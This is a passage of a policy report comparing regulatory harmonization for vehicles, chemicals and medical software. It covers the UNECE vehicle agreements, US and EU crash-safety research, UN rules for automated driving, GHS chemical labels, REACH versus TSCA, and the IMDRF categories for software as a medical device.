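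The defense is weaker for food. Governments have lost most of the food and health cases that reached a ruling, often because their risk assessment was missing or did not support the measure. Some of those measures were probably disguised protectionism. But a duty to assess the risk first is hardest to meet when a regulator faces a new hazard, because the studies do not yet exist. The right to act provisionally helps only if judges interpret it generously.

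## The 1998 vehicle agreement and the divide between the United States and Europe

Trade law lets the United States and the EU keep different car standards, and they have done so for decades. The 1958 Agreement could not harmonize these standards because it depends on government approvals and the United States uses self-certification. The United States could still join, as South Korea has, but it would have to accept foreign certificates for every UN Regulation it applied and would have none of its own to offer in return. An American lamp maker, for example, would still need a foreign authority to approve its lamps.

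### An agreement without approvals

The United States, Japan and the EU got around this with a second treaty, which dates from June 1998 and took effect in August 2000. The European Commission (1999) called it the "Parallel Agreement". Its members write global technical regulations, which set requirements for a vehicle or part and specify how to test for them. Each country decides whether a government authority or the manufacturer certifies the result.

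A global technical regulation can be based on a UN Regulation or on a national rule that a member has put on a list of candidates, or it can be written from scratch. A working party compares the existing rules, studies the costs and benefits and drafts a text. Under UNECE's *Agreement On Global Technical Regulations For Wheeled Vehicles, Equipment And Parts* (1998), the text passes only if no member present and voting objects. A member that objects must explain its objection in writing within 60 days, or its vote counts as a vote in favor.

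A country that votes in favor must put the regulation through its own rulemaking process and try to reach a decision "expeditiously". It may still decide against adopting the text if it gives its reasons. Until it decides, it must send the UN a status report every year. A country that abstains has none of these duties.

| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Vote needed | Four-fifths of votes cast | No objections |
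| Main duty | Accept approvals under the Regulations a country applies | Begin the domestic process after a yes vote |
| Duty to adopt the text | No, a country can opt out | No, but a country that voted yes must explain a refusal |
| Recognition of foreign approvals | Yes | No |
| Regulations by mid-2026 | 184 | At least 25 |

Every member has a veto because decisions require consensus, but members have little reason to use it because a yes vote commits them to so little. Implementing the agreed rules at home is harder. The members' executive committee has had to repeat its request for the yearly status reports, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and by 2016 members were drafting a resolution on how to improve implementation (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for new Special Resolution No. 2 (S.R.2)* (2016)).

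Some old differences remain between the United States and Europe, which still have no common rule for headlamps. In September 2025 the United States asked to keep its lamp standard on the list of candidates for global regulations for another five years, as it had in 2020. A standard stays on that list only until a global regulation covers the same subject.

### Pedestrian protection in US law

The regulation on pedestrian protection shows how long the domestic process can take. Its tests measure how badly the front of a car would injure a pedestrian by firing dummy heads at the hood and dummy legs at the bumper. The members, including the United States, voted to adopt it in November 2008. Countries in the 1958 system turned it into UN Regulation No. 127, which took effect in 2012.

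NHTSA, the US regulator, did not propose an American version until September 2024, almost 16 years after the vote. By then, about 15 yearly status reports had come due from the United States. The proposal covers cars and light trucks, including pickups, up to 4,536 kilograms (10,000 pounds). It takes only the head tests from the global regulation. The Federal Register (2024) notice mentions "focused enhancements" to deal with safety problems and with a legal framework specific to the United States. FR Tracker (2024), which tracks federal rules, lists a further notice that November but no final rule.

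NHTSA moved faster with its consumer ratings, which do not bind manufacturers. In its *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024), the agency adopted most of Euro NCAP's pedestrian crash tests, including the injury limits and scoring, and planned to name the models that met a minimum score. Congress had told it to add such tests. The tests were due to start with model year 2026 cars, but in September 2025 the agency postponed them by a year. A group representing nearly all major carmakers had complained that NHTSA had not published the test procedures, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

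The carmakers had a fair point about the procedures, since nobody can prepare for a test without knowing how it works. But the United States could have adopted the European tests and their procedures at any time since 2008. The treaty did not require this, and it allows a country to delay indefinitely while filing status reports.

### Which cars are safer?

If American and European cars were equally safe, the two sides could accept each other's cars without slowly aligning each rule. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, which had objected to the American door-latch test, paid researchers to find out whether the cars were equally safe. The University of Michigan led the work with SAFER, a research center at Chalmers University in Sweden, and institutes in France and Britain.

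Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles*, separated the effect of the car from the effect of the crash. A simple comparison of injury rates would have mixed the two, because Americans and Europeans have different crashes on different roads. They collected detailed crash investigations from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and several other EU countries. They kept only crashes that injured someone and caused substantial damage, and only cars from model year 2003 or later. The outcome was whether a front-seat occupant aged 13 or over died or was seriously injured.

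The researchers then built one statistical model of injury risk for American cars and another for European cars. For front and side crashes, the models accounted for how sharply the car's speed changed, the direction of impact, what the car hit, and the occupant's age and seat belt use, among other things. The researchers ran both models on the same set of crashes to estimate how many people in American crashes would have been badly hurt in European cars, and how many people in European crashes would have been badly hurt in American cars.

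| Crashes | Risk in US cars | Risk in EU cars | EU minus US, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front and side, US | 3.5% | 2.3% | −1.2 (−5.1 to 2.7) |
| Front and side, EU | 6.5% | 5.2% | −1.3 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Rollover, US | 7.1% | 12.8% | 5.7 (−6.4 to 17.9) |
| Rollover, EU | 6.7% | 10.3% | 3.6 (−5.5 to 12.8) |

European cars thus seem to protect people better in front and side crashes, and American cars in rollovers. Both advantages were largest for people without seat belts, and the European advantage was also largest in fast crashes.

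All four intervals include zero, but the researchers warned that this does not show the cars are about equally safe, because a study with too little data will also fail to find a difference. To show equivalence, they would have needed to show that any difference was small. In the journal version, Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2018) illustrated this with a margin of 2 percentage points either way. The probability that the true difference lay within that margin was 59% for front and side crashes in the United States and 39% for those in the EU. For rollovers, it was 17% in the United States and 25% in the EU. Even that margin was wide, since 2 points is more than half the risk in American cars in the first row.

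Two other methods gave stronger evidence of a difference. With the first, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that the two regions' risk models were identical, both for front and side crashes and for rollovers. The models can differ even if the average risks are close, because a factor such as not wearing a seat belt may matter more in one region's cars than in the other's. The second method compared how well different risk gaps fit the data, and the results also favored European cars in front and side crashes and American cars in rollovers.

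Which cars are safer overall depends on how common rollovers are. By the central estimates for American crashes, European cars would be safer if fewer than about 17% of the occupants were in rollovers, and American cars would be safer above that. For European crashes, the threshold is about 26%. But the intervals are too wide to base a decision on either figure.

The researchers also could not show that regulations caused the differences. Buyers in one region may choose cars that exceed the legal minimum by a wider margin, and crash ratings lead manufacturers to different designs. Americans also drive many more SUVs and pickups than Europeans do. The detailed European data came from only eight countries, where seat belt use was higher than in some other European countries.

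Separate checks on lamps and mirrors also gave mixed results. To study headlamps, the team compared pedestrian deaths at the same hour of the morning or evening just before and after the clocks changed, when the light differs but people's habits mostly do not. Darkness raised the danger about a third less in the United States than in Europe, possibly because American headlamps light up pedestrians better, but the result was not statistically significant and did not include the effect of glare. The curved driver-side mirrors the EU allows seemed to prevent more lane-change crashes than the flat ones the United States requires. That result was statistically clearer, but the European data came only from Portugal and the United Kingdom.

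The study came out during negotiations on the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a proposed trade agreement between the United States and the EU. Carmakers hoped that under it each side would recognize the other's vehicle standards. The European Commission published two test cases in early 2015, one on seat belt anchorages and one on lighting and mirrors. According to a *Briefing* on the talks by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, the Commission's papers found some standards that could count as equivalent and others that could not, but did not examine protection in a crash. The talks stopped at the end of 2016 without an agreement, for reasons that went far beyond cars.

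### Recognition through trade deals

In 2025 the US government returned to the idea during negotiations over tariffs. In a joint statement on 21 August, the United States and the EU said they intended to recognize each other's car standards. The statement is a political declaration. Each side still needs to change its law, because the EU requires type approval and the United States forbids the sale of new cars that do not meet its federal standards.

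The EU has acted on tariffs first. In June 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to legislation to carry out the EU's tariff commitments under the statement (EUbusiness' *MEPs give final green light to EU-US tariff legislation* (2026)). Lower tariffs make American cars cheaper to import but don't change whether they can legally be registered. The same month, Fogel (2026), in *Why American Vehicles Like The F-150 May Soon Be Unwelcome In Europe*, reported that the EU was considering changes that could make it difficult or impossible to import full-size pickups. Most of these trucks enter through a procedure that approves vehicles one at a time and is less demanding than approval of a whole model.

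Japan and South Korea made one-sided promises. In September 2025 the White House said that Japan was working to accept American-built cars that met US safety standards, without further tests. The United States did not offer to accept cars certified only to Japanese standards. Toyota was among the first companies to plan around the planned change, and announced that December it would bring three American-built models to Japan.

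South Korea's commitment has the longest legal history. Its free trade agreement with the United States, in force since 2012, let each American manufacturer sell up to 25,000 cars a year that met US instead of Korean safety standards. A 2018 amendment raised the limit to 50,000, and in November 2025 South Korea agreed to abolish it. Abolishing the limit may have little immediate effect, because American manufacturers had generally sold fewer cars than it allowed.

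In a *Briefing on risks to the EU vehicle market and road safety*, ETSC argues that American and European standards are not equivalent. It points to a 25% rise in American road deaths, which it attributes partly to heavier vehicles and weaker rules. It also cites the industry's own study as showing that European cars were 33% safer in common front and side crashes. Its other main objection is that the United States has no pedestrian protection requirements, while EU policy also considers people outside the car.

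The objection about pedestrians is the strongest. It does not depend on a statistical estimate, and NHTSA conceded much of it by proposing a standard in 2024. The objection about road deaths is weaker because deaths also depend on speed, alcohol and how much people drive. The objection based on the 33% figure is weaker too, because that figure applies to European cars in American crashes. The EU has to decide about American cars on European roads, where the same study estimated the advantage of European cars at 20%. Neither figure counts rollovers, in which European cars did worse.

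Manufacturers reply that it is expensive to test one model under two sets of rules and adapt its design to each. American carmakers regard their own system as at least as strict as the European one. The US government has long listed Japan's refusal to accept American certification as a trade barrier. These are reasons why recognition would be useful, but they are not evidence that the cars are equally safe.

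A better reply might be that few such cars would be sold. If one in 20 cars in European crashes were American, and the study's central estimate were right, the average risk to occupants in front and side crashes would rise by less than 0.07 percentage points. But this calculation leaves out pedestrians, and sales could grow once manufacturers could choose which rules to follow.

### Automated driving

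The two systems have agreed on the same technical requirements for a newer subject, automated driving systems, which do all the steering, braking and signaling themselves. On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 Agreement and a global technical regulation under the 1998 Agreement. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that twelve members voted for the global technical regulation, including the United States, China, the EU, Japan and Russia, and that Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

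The final drafting took two years, with 11 hybrid and 24 online meetings, although the wider effort goes back about a decade. Officials from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly led the group. Its four secretaries came from carmakers' associations and technical bodies, so industry was again closely involved in the drafting.

A fixed test works for a headlamp because a laboratory can measure the beam under the conditions that matter. No list of tests could cover everything a driverless car may meet on the road, and a manufacturer could design its software to pass a known list. The new rules require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but they do not reduce this to one number. The manufacturer must instead present a safety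 case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on sale. Researchers have proposed similar documents for frontier AI models.

Suppose a company wants to sell a driverless taxi that operates on city streets in daylight and light rain. It must first define those limits precisely. It claims, for example, that the taxi will avoid a child who runs out from behind a parked van, and supports the claim with simulations, track tests and trials on public roads. It must also show that its simulations are credible. If the taxi is in a collision during these trials, the company must investigate the cause and, if the system contributed, show how it has fixed the problem.

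Auditors meanwhile examine the company's safety management system, which covers how it finds hazards, controls software changes and responds to incidents throughout the product's life. These audits matter because a software update can change how a car drives after it has passed every test.

The assessor then runs tests to check the company's claims. Draft guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs lets the assessor choose scenarios inside the taxi's declared limits, at their edge or beyond them, so the company cannot do what Volkswagen did and prepare for a single known course. After the taxi goes on sale, the company must monitor its performance and report serious events. The company must still meet some fixed requirements, such as fitting a device that records safety data. WP.29 also amended about 90 existing Regulations so that they still apply to cars without a steering wheel or pedals.

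A safety case depends much more on judgment than a headlamp test does. Two competent authorities could read the same argument and disagree about whether the evidence was sufficient, which makes it harder for one country to rely on another's approval. Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's expertise would also apply to countries that receive another country's approval. The United Kingdom answered that they applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A country may therefore have to accept a taxi based on a safety case that its own officials lack the skills to assess. The draft guidance also does not require test laboratories to be accredited. The working group has listed the mutual recognition provisions for review, and its mandate runs for another three years.

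Another question for later is whether the definition of "other road users" should include animals. An expert from Sentient Futures, an organization concerned with animals and AI, had proposed this, and some other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs as well as motorsport, describes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

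The two texts have different effects in practice. UN News expected both to take effect in about a month, but the UN Regulation is still in its six-month objection period. Once it takes effect, the usual recognition of approvals will apply. The global technical regulation has been on the UN's register since the day of the vote, but it has no effect on manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. In one of its paragraphs, the drafters replaced "approval authority" with "assessment", which suits countries without such an authority.

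National versions may soon differ. China told the working party in January 2026 that its own regulation builds on the global draft but adds more detailed provisions. At the same meeting, the United States said it planned to publish the draft for public comment. NHTSA is adapting standards that assume a human driver, and its long-term plans include finding performance measures for automated driving, according to Sidley. If the United States has neither adopted nor rejected the global regulation by 24 June 2027, its first status report will be due within 60 days.

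## Shared chemical labels and data, different decisions in the EU and the US

Since 2003 chemical regulators have also had a global text on classifying and labeling chemicals, but countries' versions of it differ. Before then, countries could draw opposite conclusions from the same animal test. UN training material gives the example of a substance that kills half of a group of rats at a dose of 257 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The United States and Japan classed it as toxic, the EU as harmful, New Zealand as hazardous and India as non-toxic.

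At the 1992 UN conference on environment and development in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed to aim for a common system for classifying and labelling chemicals by 2000, "if feasible". The OECD wrote the criteria for health and environmental hazards, a UN committee on dangerous goods covered physical hazards such as explosives, and the International Labour Organization worked on labels. The UN published the first edition of the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) in 2003 and revises it every two years.

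The GHS has about 30 hazard classes, such as flammable liquids, skin sensitization and cancer. Most classes have categories, which usually reflect how severe the hazard is or, for cancer, how strong the evidence is. The category determines the label's wording and whether it carries one of nine pictograms. Suppliers also provide a safety data sheet with 16 sections in a fixed order, so a nurse in any participating country can find the first-aid advice in section 4. The system does not require new tests. Companies classify their products from existing data, and two companies can classify the same substance differently.

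### One test result, two labels

The class for acute oral toxicity uses the LD50, the single dose that kills half of the test animals.

| LD50, mg per kg of body weight | Category | Pictogram | Wording on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 1 | Skull and crossbones | Danger: fatal if swallowed |
| Over 5, up to 50 | 2 | Skull and crossbones | Danger: fatal if swallowed |
| Over 50, up to 300 | 3 | Skull and crossbones | Danger: toxic if swallowed |
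| Over 300, up to 2,000 | 4 | Exclamation mark | Warning: harmful if swallowed |
| Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | 5 | None | Warning: may be harmful if swallowed |

The substance from the training material falls into Category 3 at 257 milligrams, and its label carries a skull and the words "toxic if swallowed".

An industrial chemical about as poisonous as table salt, which has an LD50 in rats of roughly 3,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, belongs in GHS Category 5. China uses that category, so a drum of the chemical carries a warning about swallowing there. The EU and the United States did not adopt it, so the same drum needs no such warning in either place. As Trace One's *Europe* explains, the GHS lets each country decide which hazard classes and categories to adopt. The UN calls these options building blocks. A country may leave a block out, but it is not supposed to move the boundaries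 of one it adopts, so most differences are warnings that appear in one country and not in another.

Labels can also differ within a country. The United States applies the GHS to workplaces but not to pesticide labels, which follow an older EPA scale. A pesticide with an LD50 of 257 milligrams gets the word "Warning" and no skull, while a drum of the same substance in a factory would carry "Danger" and a skull.

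### Who uses the system

Japan began applying the GHS in 2006, the EU in 2009, the United States in 2012 and Canada in 2015. Over 70 countries have adopted it or are working to do so, according to a statement to the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC, 2025). That number includes countries with no rules in force yet, although governments had aimed for full implementation by 2008. UNITAR, the UN's training institute, has written a model law that Caribbean countries can copy word for word or adjust.

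Countries also follow different editions of the GHS. The UN published the eleventh in September 2025, and by May 2026 no jurisdiction had fully adopted it, according to GHS Pictograms, an anonymous compliance website. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) last updated its rules in May 2024, mainly following the seventh edition, from 2017. It gave companies deadlines that run into 2028.

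In 2023 the EU added hazard classes that are not in the UN text. They cover endocrine disruptors, which interfere with hormones, and substances that persist in the environment and either build up in living things or spread through water. The new classes have applied to all substances on the EU market since 1 November 2026, and mixtures already on sale have until May 2028 to comply. A chemical can therefore carry the statement "may cause endocrine disruption in humans" in the EU without any similar statement in the US. The EU has pressed the UN to add similar classes, which would presumably be optional.

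According to *Chemikalien-Omnibus* (Dobler, 2026), the Council, which represents the EU member states, gave final approval in November 2026 to a package that allows companies 15 months instead of six to change their labels and should save at least €363 million.

### Who supplies the data and who has to prove the case

A label describes a chemical's hazards but does not specify how a government should respond to them. The EU makes that decision for most industrial chemicals under REACH, a 2006 regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorization and restriction of chemicals. The United States uses the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, which Congress rewrote in 2016.

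| | REACH | TSCA since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Data on chemicals already in use | Companies must supply them to stay on the market | The EPA gathers them and can order tests |
| Burden of proof | On companies for registration and authorization, on authorities for restrictions | On the EPA |
| Trigger for restriction | Unacceptable risk, or in some cases the hazard category alone | Unreasonable risk from the chemical's uses |
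| Role of costs | Part of the decision to restrict | Excluded from the finding of risk, considered in choosing the remedy |

Under REACH, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. The data requirements grow with the tonnage, and companies that register the same substance must share their animal studies. The agency has registrations for more than 22,000 substances but examines only some of the files in depth.

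Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, about 62,000 chemicals already in commerce could stay on the market without new data. The EPA could order tests only after showing that a chemical might be dangerous or that people had substantial exposure to it, and both were hard to show without the tests. By the mid-2000s, the agency had required testing for fewer than 200 of those chemicals and had restricted five. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, partly because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to control the risk. For the next 25 years, the EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under that part of the law.

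The 2016 amendments removed the least-burdensome test, made it easier for the EPA to order studies and required it to work through existing chemicals in order of priority. According to *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the EPA picks a high-priority chemical, evaluates its risks and determines whether they are unreasonable. If they are, it must regulate the chemical. Companies still do not have to submit a fixed set of safety data with a new chemical, because the United States never made the OECD's recommended list a legal requirement.

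REACH only partly makes industry prove safety, although it is commonly described as doing so. Companies must supply data to register a substance, and they must justify each continued use of the few substances on the EU's authorization list. But when the EU wants to restrict a chemical, a member state or the European Chemicals Agency has to make the case, much as the EPA does in the US. Hazard categories matter more in Europe, however. If the EU places a substance in one of its two highest categories for causing cancer, companies generally may not sell it to the public, whatever the exposure.

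### Methylene chloride in both systems

Methylene chloride is a solvent used to strip paint, degrease metal and make other chemicals. Its vapor can knock a person out within minutes, and the body turns some of it into carbon monoxide. It killed at least 85 people in the United States between 1980 and 2018, many of them workers refinishing bathtubs. In a US government study from 1986, mice that breathed high concentrations for two years developed lung and liver tumors. EU and US regulators have used that study, and largely the same other research, ever since.

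The EU acted first on paint strippers containing methylene chloride. A 2009 decision, now part of REACH, took them off the consumer market by the end of 2011 and barred most professionals from using them from June 2012. Member states may exempt specially trained professionals, and factories may still use the strippers with ventilation and other precautions. The United States did not ban methylene chloride in consumer paint removers until 2019.

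The EPA then went much further. Its June 2020 evaluation covered 53 uses and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them (Bergeson 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). In 2022 the agency made one finding for the chemical as a whole instead of one for each use, and it stopped assuming that workers wear protective equipment. Without that assumption, five more uses contributed to the risk, for a total of 52. The rule that followed in May 2024 banned 40 uses and allowed 13 under strict exposure limits.

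On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the rule. According to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026), the court held that the EPA had to judge each use separately and had too little evidence to assume that workers go without protection. The court also read the law as allowing restrictions only "to the extent necessary". Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reports that the EPA, by then under a new administration, had already told the court it would no longer support two of the positions in its own brief.

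The ruling leaves American contractors freer than most European ones to strip paint with methylene chloride. The 2019 ban on consumer paint removers was not at issue in the case and seems to remain in force.

### Where the two sides part

The limits for workers who breathe the solvent over an eight-hour day help to locate the disagreement.

| Limit | Parts per million | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
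| EU, 2017 | 100 | Carbon monoxide in the blood |
| OSHA, 1997 | 25 | Tumors in mice, and what industry could achieve |
| EPA, 2024, struck down in 2026 | 2 | Liver damage in rats |

All three authorities knew about the mouse tumors but disagreed about what they meant, so the selection of studies explains little of the difference between their decisions. Mice break down much of the solvent by a chemical route that is far less active in people. The EU's scientific advisers therefore gave the tumors little weight and set a limit to keep carbon monoxide in the blood low. OSHA used a model to adjust for the difference between species and still found a substantial cancer risk. The EU also places methylene chloride in its lowest cancer category, "suspected", so the stricter rules for carcinogens do not apply to it.

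The law accounts for much of the gap between the two American limits. OSHA may not demand more than industry can feasibly do. It estimated that about 3.6 of every 1,000 workers exposed at its limit of 25 parts per million for a whole career would still die of cancer. The EPA had to decide, without considering cost, whether the risk was unreasonable, and it based its limit on an effect that appears at lower exposures. The two agencies' limits were further apart than OSHA's and the EU's. The EPA's was more than 12 times as strict as OSHA's, while OSHA's is four times as strict as the EU's. The EU figure is a benchmark for national limits, and Germany and France have set theirs at 50 parts per million.

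Exposure assumptions matter for the bans. EU legislators blamed worker deaths partly on poor ventilation and inadequate protective equipment, which is close to the assumption that the EPA made and the Fifth Circuit rejected. The legislators could act on that judgment with little fear of the courts, since EU judges normally overturn a technical decision only for a manifest error. They sometimes find one, as in 2022, when the EU's General Court annulled the classification of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen. American judges demand more of the EPA. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, notes that the agency must support its decisions under TSCA with "substantial evidence", a more rigorous standard than the one for most federal rules. Bergeson's law firm advises chemical companies, but the standard is in the statute.

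The weedkiller glyphosate is a better example of a dispute over which studies count. In 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) called it "probably carcinogenic to humans", while the EPA and the EU's agencies found it unlikely to cause cancer or found that it did not meet the criteria for a carcinogen. IARC considered only publicly available studies and judged hazard, not risk at real exposures. The regulators also used unpublished company studies. In a 2019 comparison of the evidence on genetic damage, Benbrook found that nearly all the company tests on the EPA's list were negative, while most of the published tests IARC relied on were positive. He has been an expert witness for people suing the manufacturer, but anyone can check his count against the two agencies' lists.

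The disagreement over glyphosate was not between the EU and the US. The EU renewed its approval of glyphosate in 2023 for ten years. In 2022, a US appeals court threw out the EPA's finding on human health because the agency had not followed its own cancer guidelines, and the EPA is still redoing the work. In August 2026, it asked for comments on its search of the scientific literature (Aidala, 2026, *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment*).

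### Different values or bad science?

Some people think it is legitimate for the EU and the US to make different decisions from the same data. How many cancers a society will tolerate in exchange for a cheap solvent is a political question, and voters in different places may answer it differently. If so, sharing more data would change little, and a foreign government has no good reason to complain.

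Others see the different decisions as a failure to use the same science. Whether mouse tumors predict human cancer is a question of fact, and the answer must be the same in the EU and the US. If the EU's advisers were right, OSHA has made American companies pay to prevent a danger that barely exists, but if they were wrong, European workers may legally breathe four times as much of a carcinogen as American workers. The Fifth Circuit's ruling partly fits this view, because the court found that the EPA had not met the law's requirement to use the best available science.

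Both accounts are partly true of methylene chloride. Disagreement about the facts explains much of the gap between the European limit and OSHA's, and a joint review of the mouse data might narrow it. Such a review would not narrow the gap between OSHA and the EPA, which comes largely from what Congress told each agency to consider. A regulator can also present a political choice as a scientific one, for instance by assuming that every worker wears a respirator. When agencies state such assumptions openly, it is easier to see whether they disagree about facts or policy.

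Courts can also divide over the same statute. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had told the Fifth Circuit that judging the chemical as a whole overstated the risk and ignored practices that reduce it, while the New York Attorney General (2025) and counterparts in other states defended the EPA. In a case about trichloroethylene, another solvent, states are asking a different appeals court to accept that the EPA may regulate the risk from a chemical as a whole, according to their brief, published by the California Attorney General (2026). In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit faulted the EPA for doing too little about the flame retardant decaBDE. Borst (2026) reports in *Court orders EPA to redo Biden-era flame retardant rule* that the agency must restrict decaBDE in recycled plastics, waste and sewage sludge or explain better why it will not.

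### Is Europe always stricter?

Famous disputes are a poor sample for testing the common belief that Europe regulates on suspicion and the United States waits for proof, because people remember the cases that caused conflict. Hormones in beef and sulfoxaflor are two such cases, and both fit the belief.

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005), tried to avoid this problem. They listed nearly 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment, drew 100 of them at random, and judged whether Europe or the United States regulated each one more strictly in each year from 1970 to 2004. Averaged over all the risks, they found no significant difference. Europe had become somewhat stricter relative to the United States since about 1990, but for most risks their relative strictness had not changed.

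The study compared written rules, not their enforcement, and weighted trivial and deadly risks equally. It also ended two years before the EU adopted REACH, so it does not show how the two sides compare on industrial chemicals today. Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) describes a clearer reversal, with the United States generally stricter until about 1990 and Europe since, but it relies on cases Vogel selected.

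Pesticides are the strongest evidence for European strictness. In 2019, Donley, a scientist at an American conservation group, counted 72 pesticides that American farmers could use outdoors and that the EU had banned or was phasing out. Some of these disappeared without the EU having found them dangerous. When the EU reviewed its roughly 1,000 older pesticide ingredients, about two-thirds dropped out because companies withdrew them or never supplied a complete dossier, and only about 70 failed on safety. The EU's demand for data removed far more ingredients than its judgments about risk did. Whether these removals made anyone safer depends on what farmers used instead.

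### Changes up to December 2026

The European Commission promised in 2020 to revise REACH, but its internal review board rejected a draft in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 environment commissioner Jessika Roswall announced that no proposal would follow. She said that reopening the law would not help when companies needed certainty (Ranger 2026, *EU REACH regulation*). The German chemical industry association welcomed the decision. Campaigners blamed lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group critical of corporate influence, counted 93 Commission meetings with industry and 14 with civil society, according to the Food Packaging Forum. The count shows that industry had more access, but the sector's high energy costs gave the Commission a separate reason to hesitate.

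The Commission can still change the annexes to REACH without a vote of the whole European Parliament. Through such changes it could ask for more data on chemicals made in small amounts, but a duty to register polymers, the main ingredients of plastics, appears to be no longer under consideration, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Commission also continues to restrict individual substances. By July 2026, it had adopted 11 restrictions since 2022 and had six more in the final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026).

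The Commission has proposed pesticide approvals without an end date, which would remove the routine review that now forces companies to update their data. *Bekämpningsmedel på obestämd tid* (Sandin, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament struggled to agree on a compromise and in November 2026 postponed a decisive vote.

In the United States, the EPA proposed in September 2025 to return to judging each use of a chemical separately, and the Fifth Circuit has since held that the law requires this. Congress is also considering changes, and *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026) describes the drafts that the House released in January 2026 and the Senate in February. Congress had an occasion to amend the law because the EPA's authority to charge companies fees for its chemical reviews was due to expire on 30 September. The fees can cover up to a quarter of the program's costs or $25 million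 a year, whichever is lower. Industry wants faster reviews of new chemicals, while some environmental groups argue that the 2016 law is still too new to rewrite, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026).

Britain's experience since leaving the EU shows that a regulator may be willing to accept foreign data but lack access to them. Britain copied REACH into its own law, but it lost access to the European Chemicals Agency's files, and the studies in them belong to the companies that paid for them. The government estimated that buying the rights to reuse those studies in Britain would cost industry around £2 billion. It is working on a cheaper system, and in December 2025 it confirmed plans to move the first deadline for submitting full data from October 2026 to October 2029.

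## Software as a medical device, from 2011

Medical software is harder to regulate through testing and approval than chemicals or vehicle parts, because its maker can send an update to thousands of hospitals overnight. A chemical stays the same after a laboratory has tested it, and a manufacturer that redesigns a headlamp has to return to the approval authority. Device regulators had been harmonizing their rules for about twenty years when they took up medical software, and they had just removed industry's formal role in their decisions.

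### From task force to regulators' forum

The United States, Canada, the EU, Japan and Australia created the Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF) in 1992. Like the early ICH, it had both regulators and industry representatives on its steering committee. Each of the three founding regions could send up to four of each, according to GHTF (2010), and industry chose the vice chair. Most of Asia had no place in it, so regulators and companies there formed a separate group, now called the Global Harmonization Working Party.

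In 2011 the regulators began planning a replacement, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which first met in Singapore in early 2012. Ramaley (2026), in *Regulatory Harmonization*, writes that the FDA wanted to take industry out of formal decisions and set up a joint audit program. ICH also gave regulators more say that year, which the European Commission had insisted on after a scandal over the French drug Mediator (NSF Health Sciences, *Revised ICH process*, 2012). ICH still kept industry associations as members.

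Only regulators make decisions in the device forum. They decide by consensus, and a member may opt out of implementing a decision in exceptional cases (IMDRF (2024)). Companies can propose topics, comment on drafts and join working groups that do not handle confidential information. According to National Law Review, the group that wrote the forum's best-known text on software included trade associations and individual companies, so the forum differs less from ICH in who drafts documents than in who votes on them.

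According to IMDRF (2025), a working group should finish a document within 18 to 24 months, whereas recent ICH guidelines took four to ten years. That comparison overstates the forum's advantage, because the shorter figure is a target and the forum's documents are voluntary and seldom specify a test in detail. Ramaley, who works for a maker of dental equipment, also objects that the forum reaches consensus by restricting who takes part. A new member needs the unanimous consent of the current 12 members. The rival working party has more than three times as many member economies, and many of them have small agencies that would struggle to evaluate a complex AI device.

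### One stroke program in three classifications

In 2013 the forum defined "software as a medical device" as software that serves a medical purpose "without being part of a hardware medical device". A phone app that displays MRI scans for diagnosis qualifies, but the program that runs an infusion pump's motor does not, because the pump cannot work without it.

IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sorted such software into four categories, with IV the highest, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how doctors use the output.

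| Patient's condition | Output used to treat or diagnose | Output used to guide the next step | Output used as background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not serious | II | I | I |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Critical | IV | III | II |

Software in the first column leads to immediate or near-term action. Software in the second helps doctors choose the next test or treatment, for instance by identifying urgent cases. Software in the third only adds background information.

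The forum assigns Category IV to a program that distinguishes strokes caused by a blocked artery from those caused by bleeding, because doctors use the result to choose the treatment, and a clot-dissolving drug that can save a patient with a blocked artery can kill one who is bleeding. A program that only alerts a specialist to a suspected blockage would fall into Category III, because the specialist still reads the scan.

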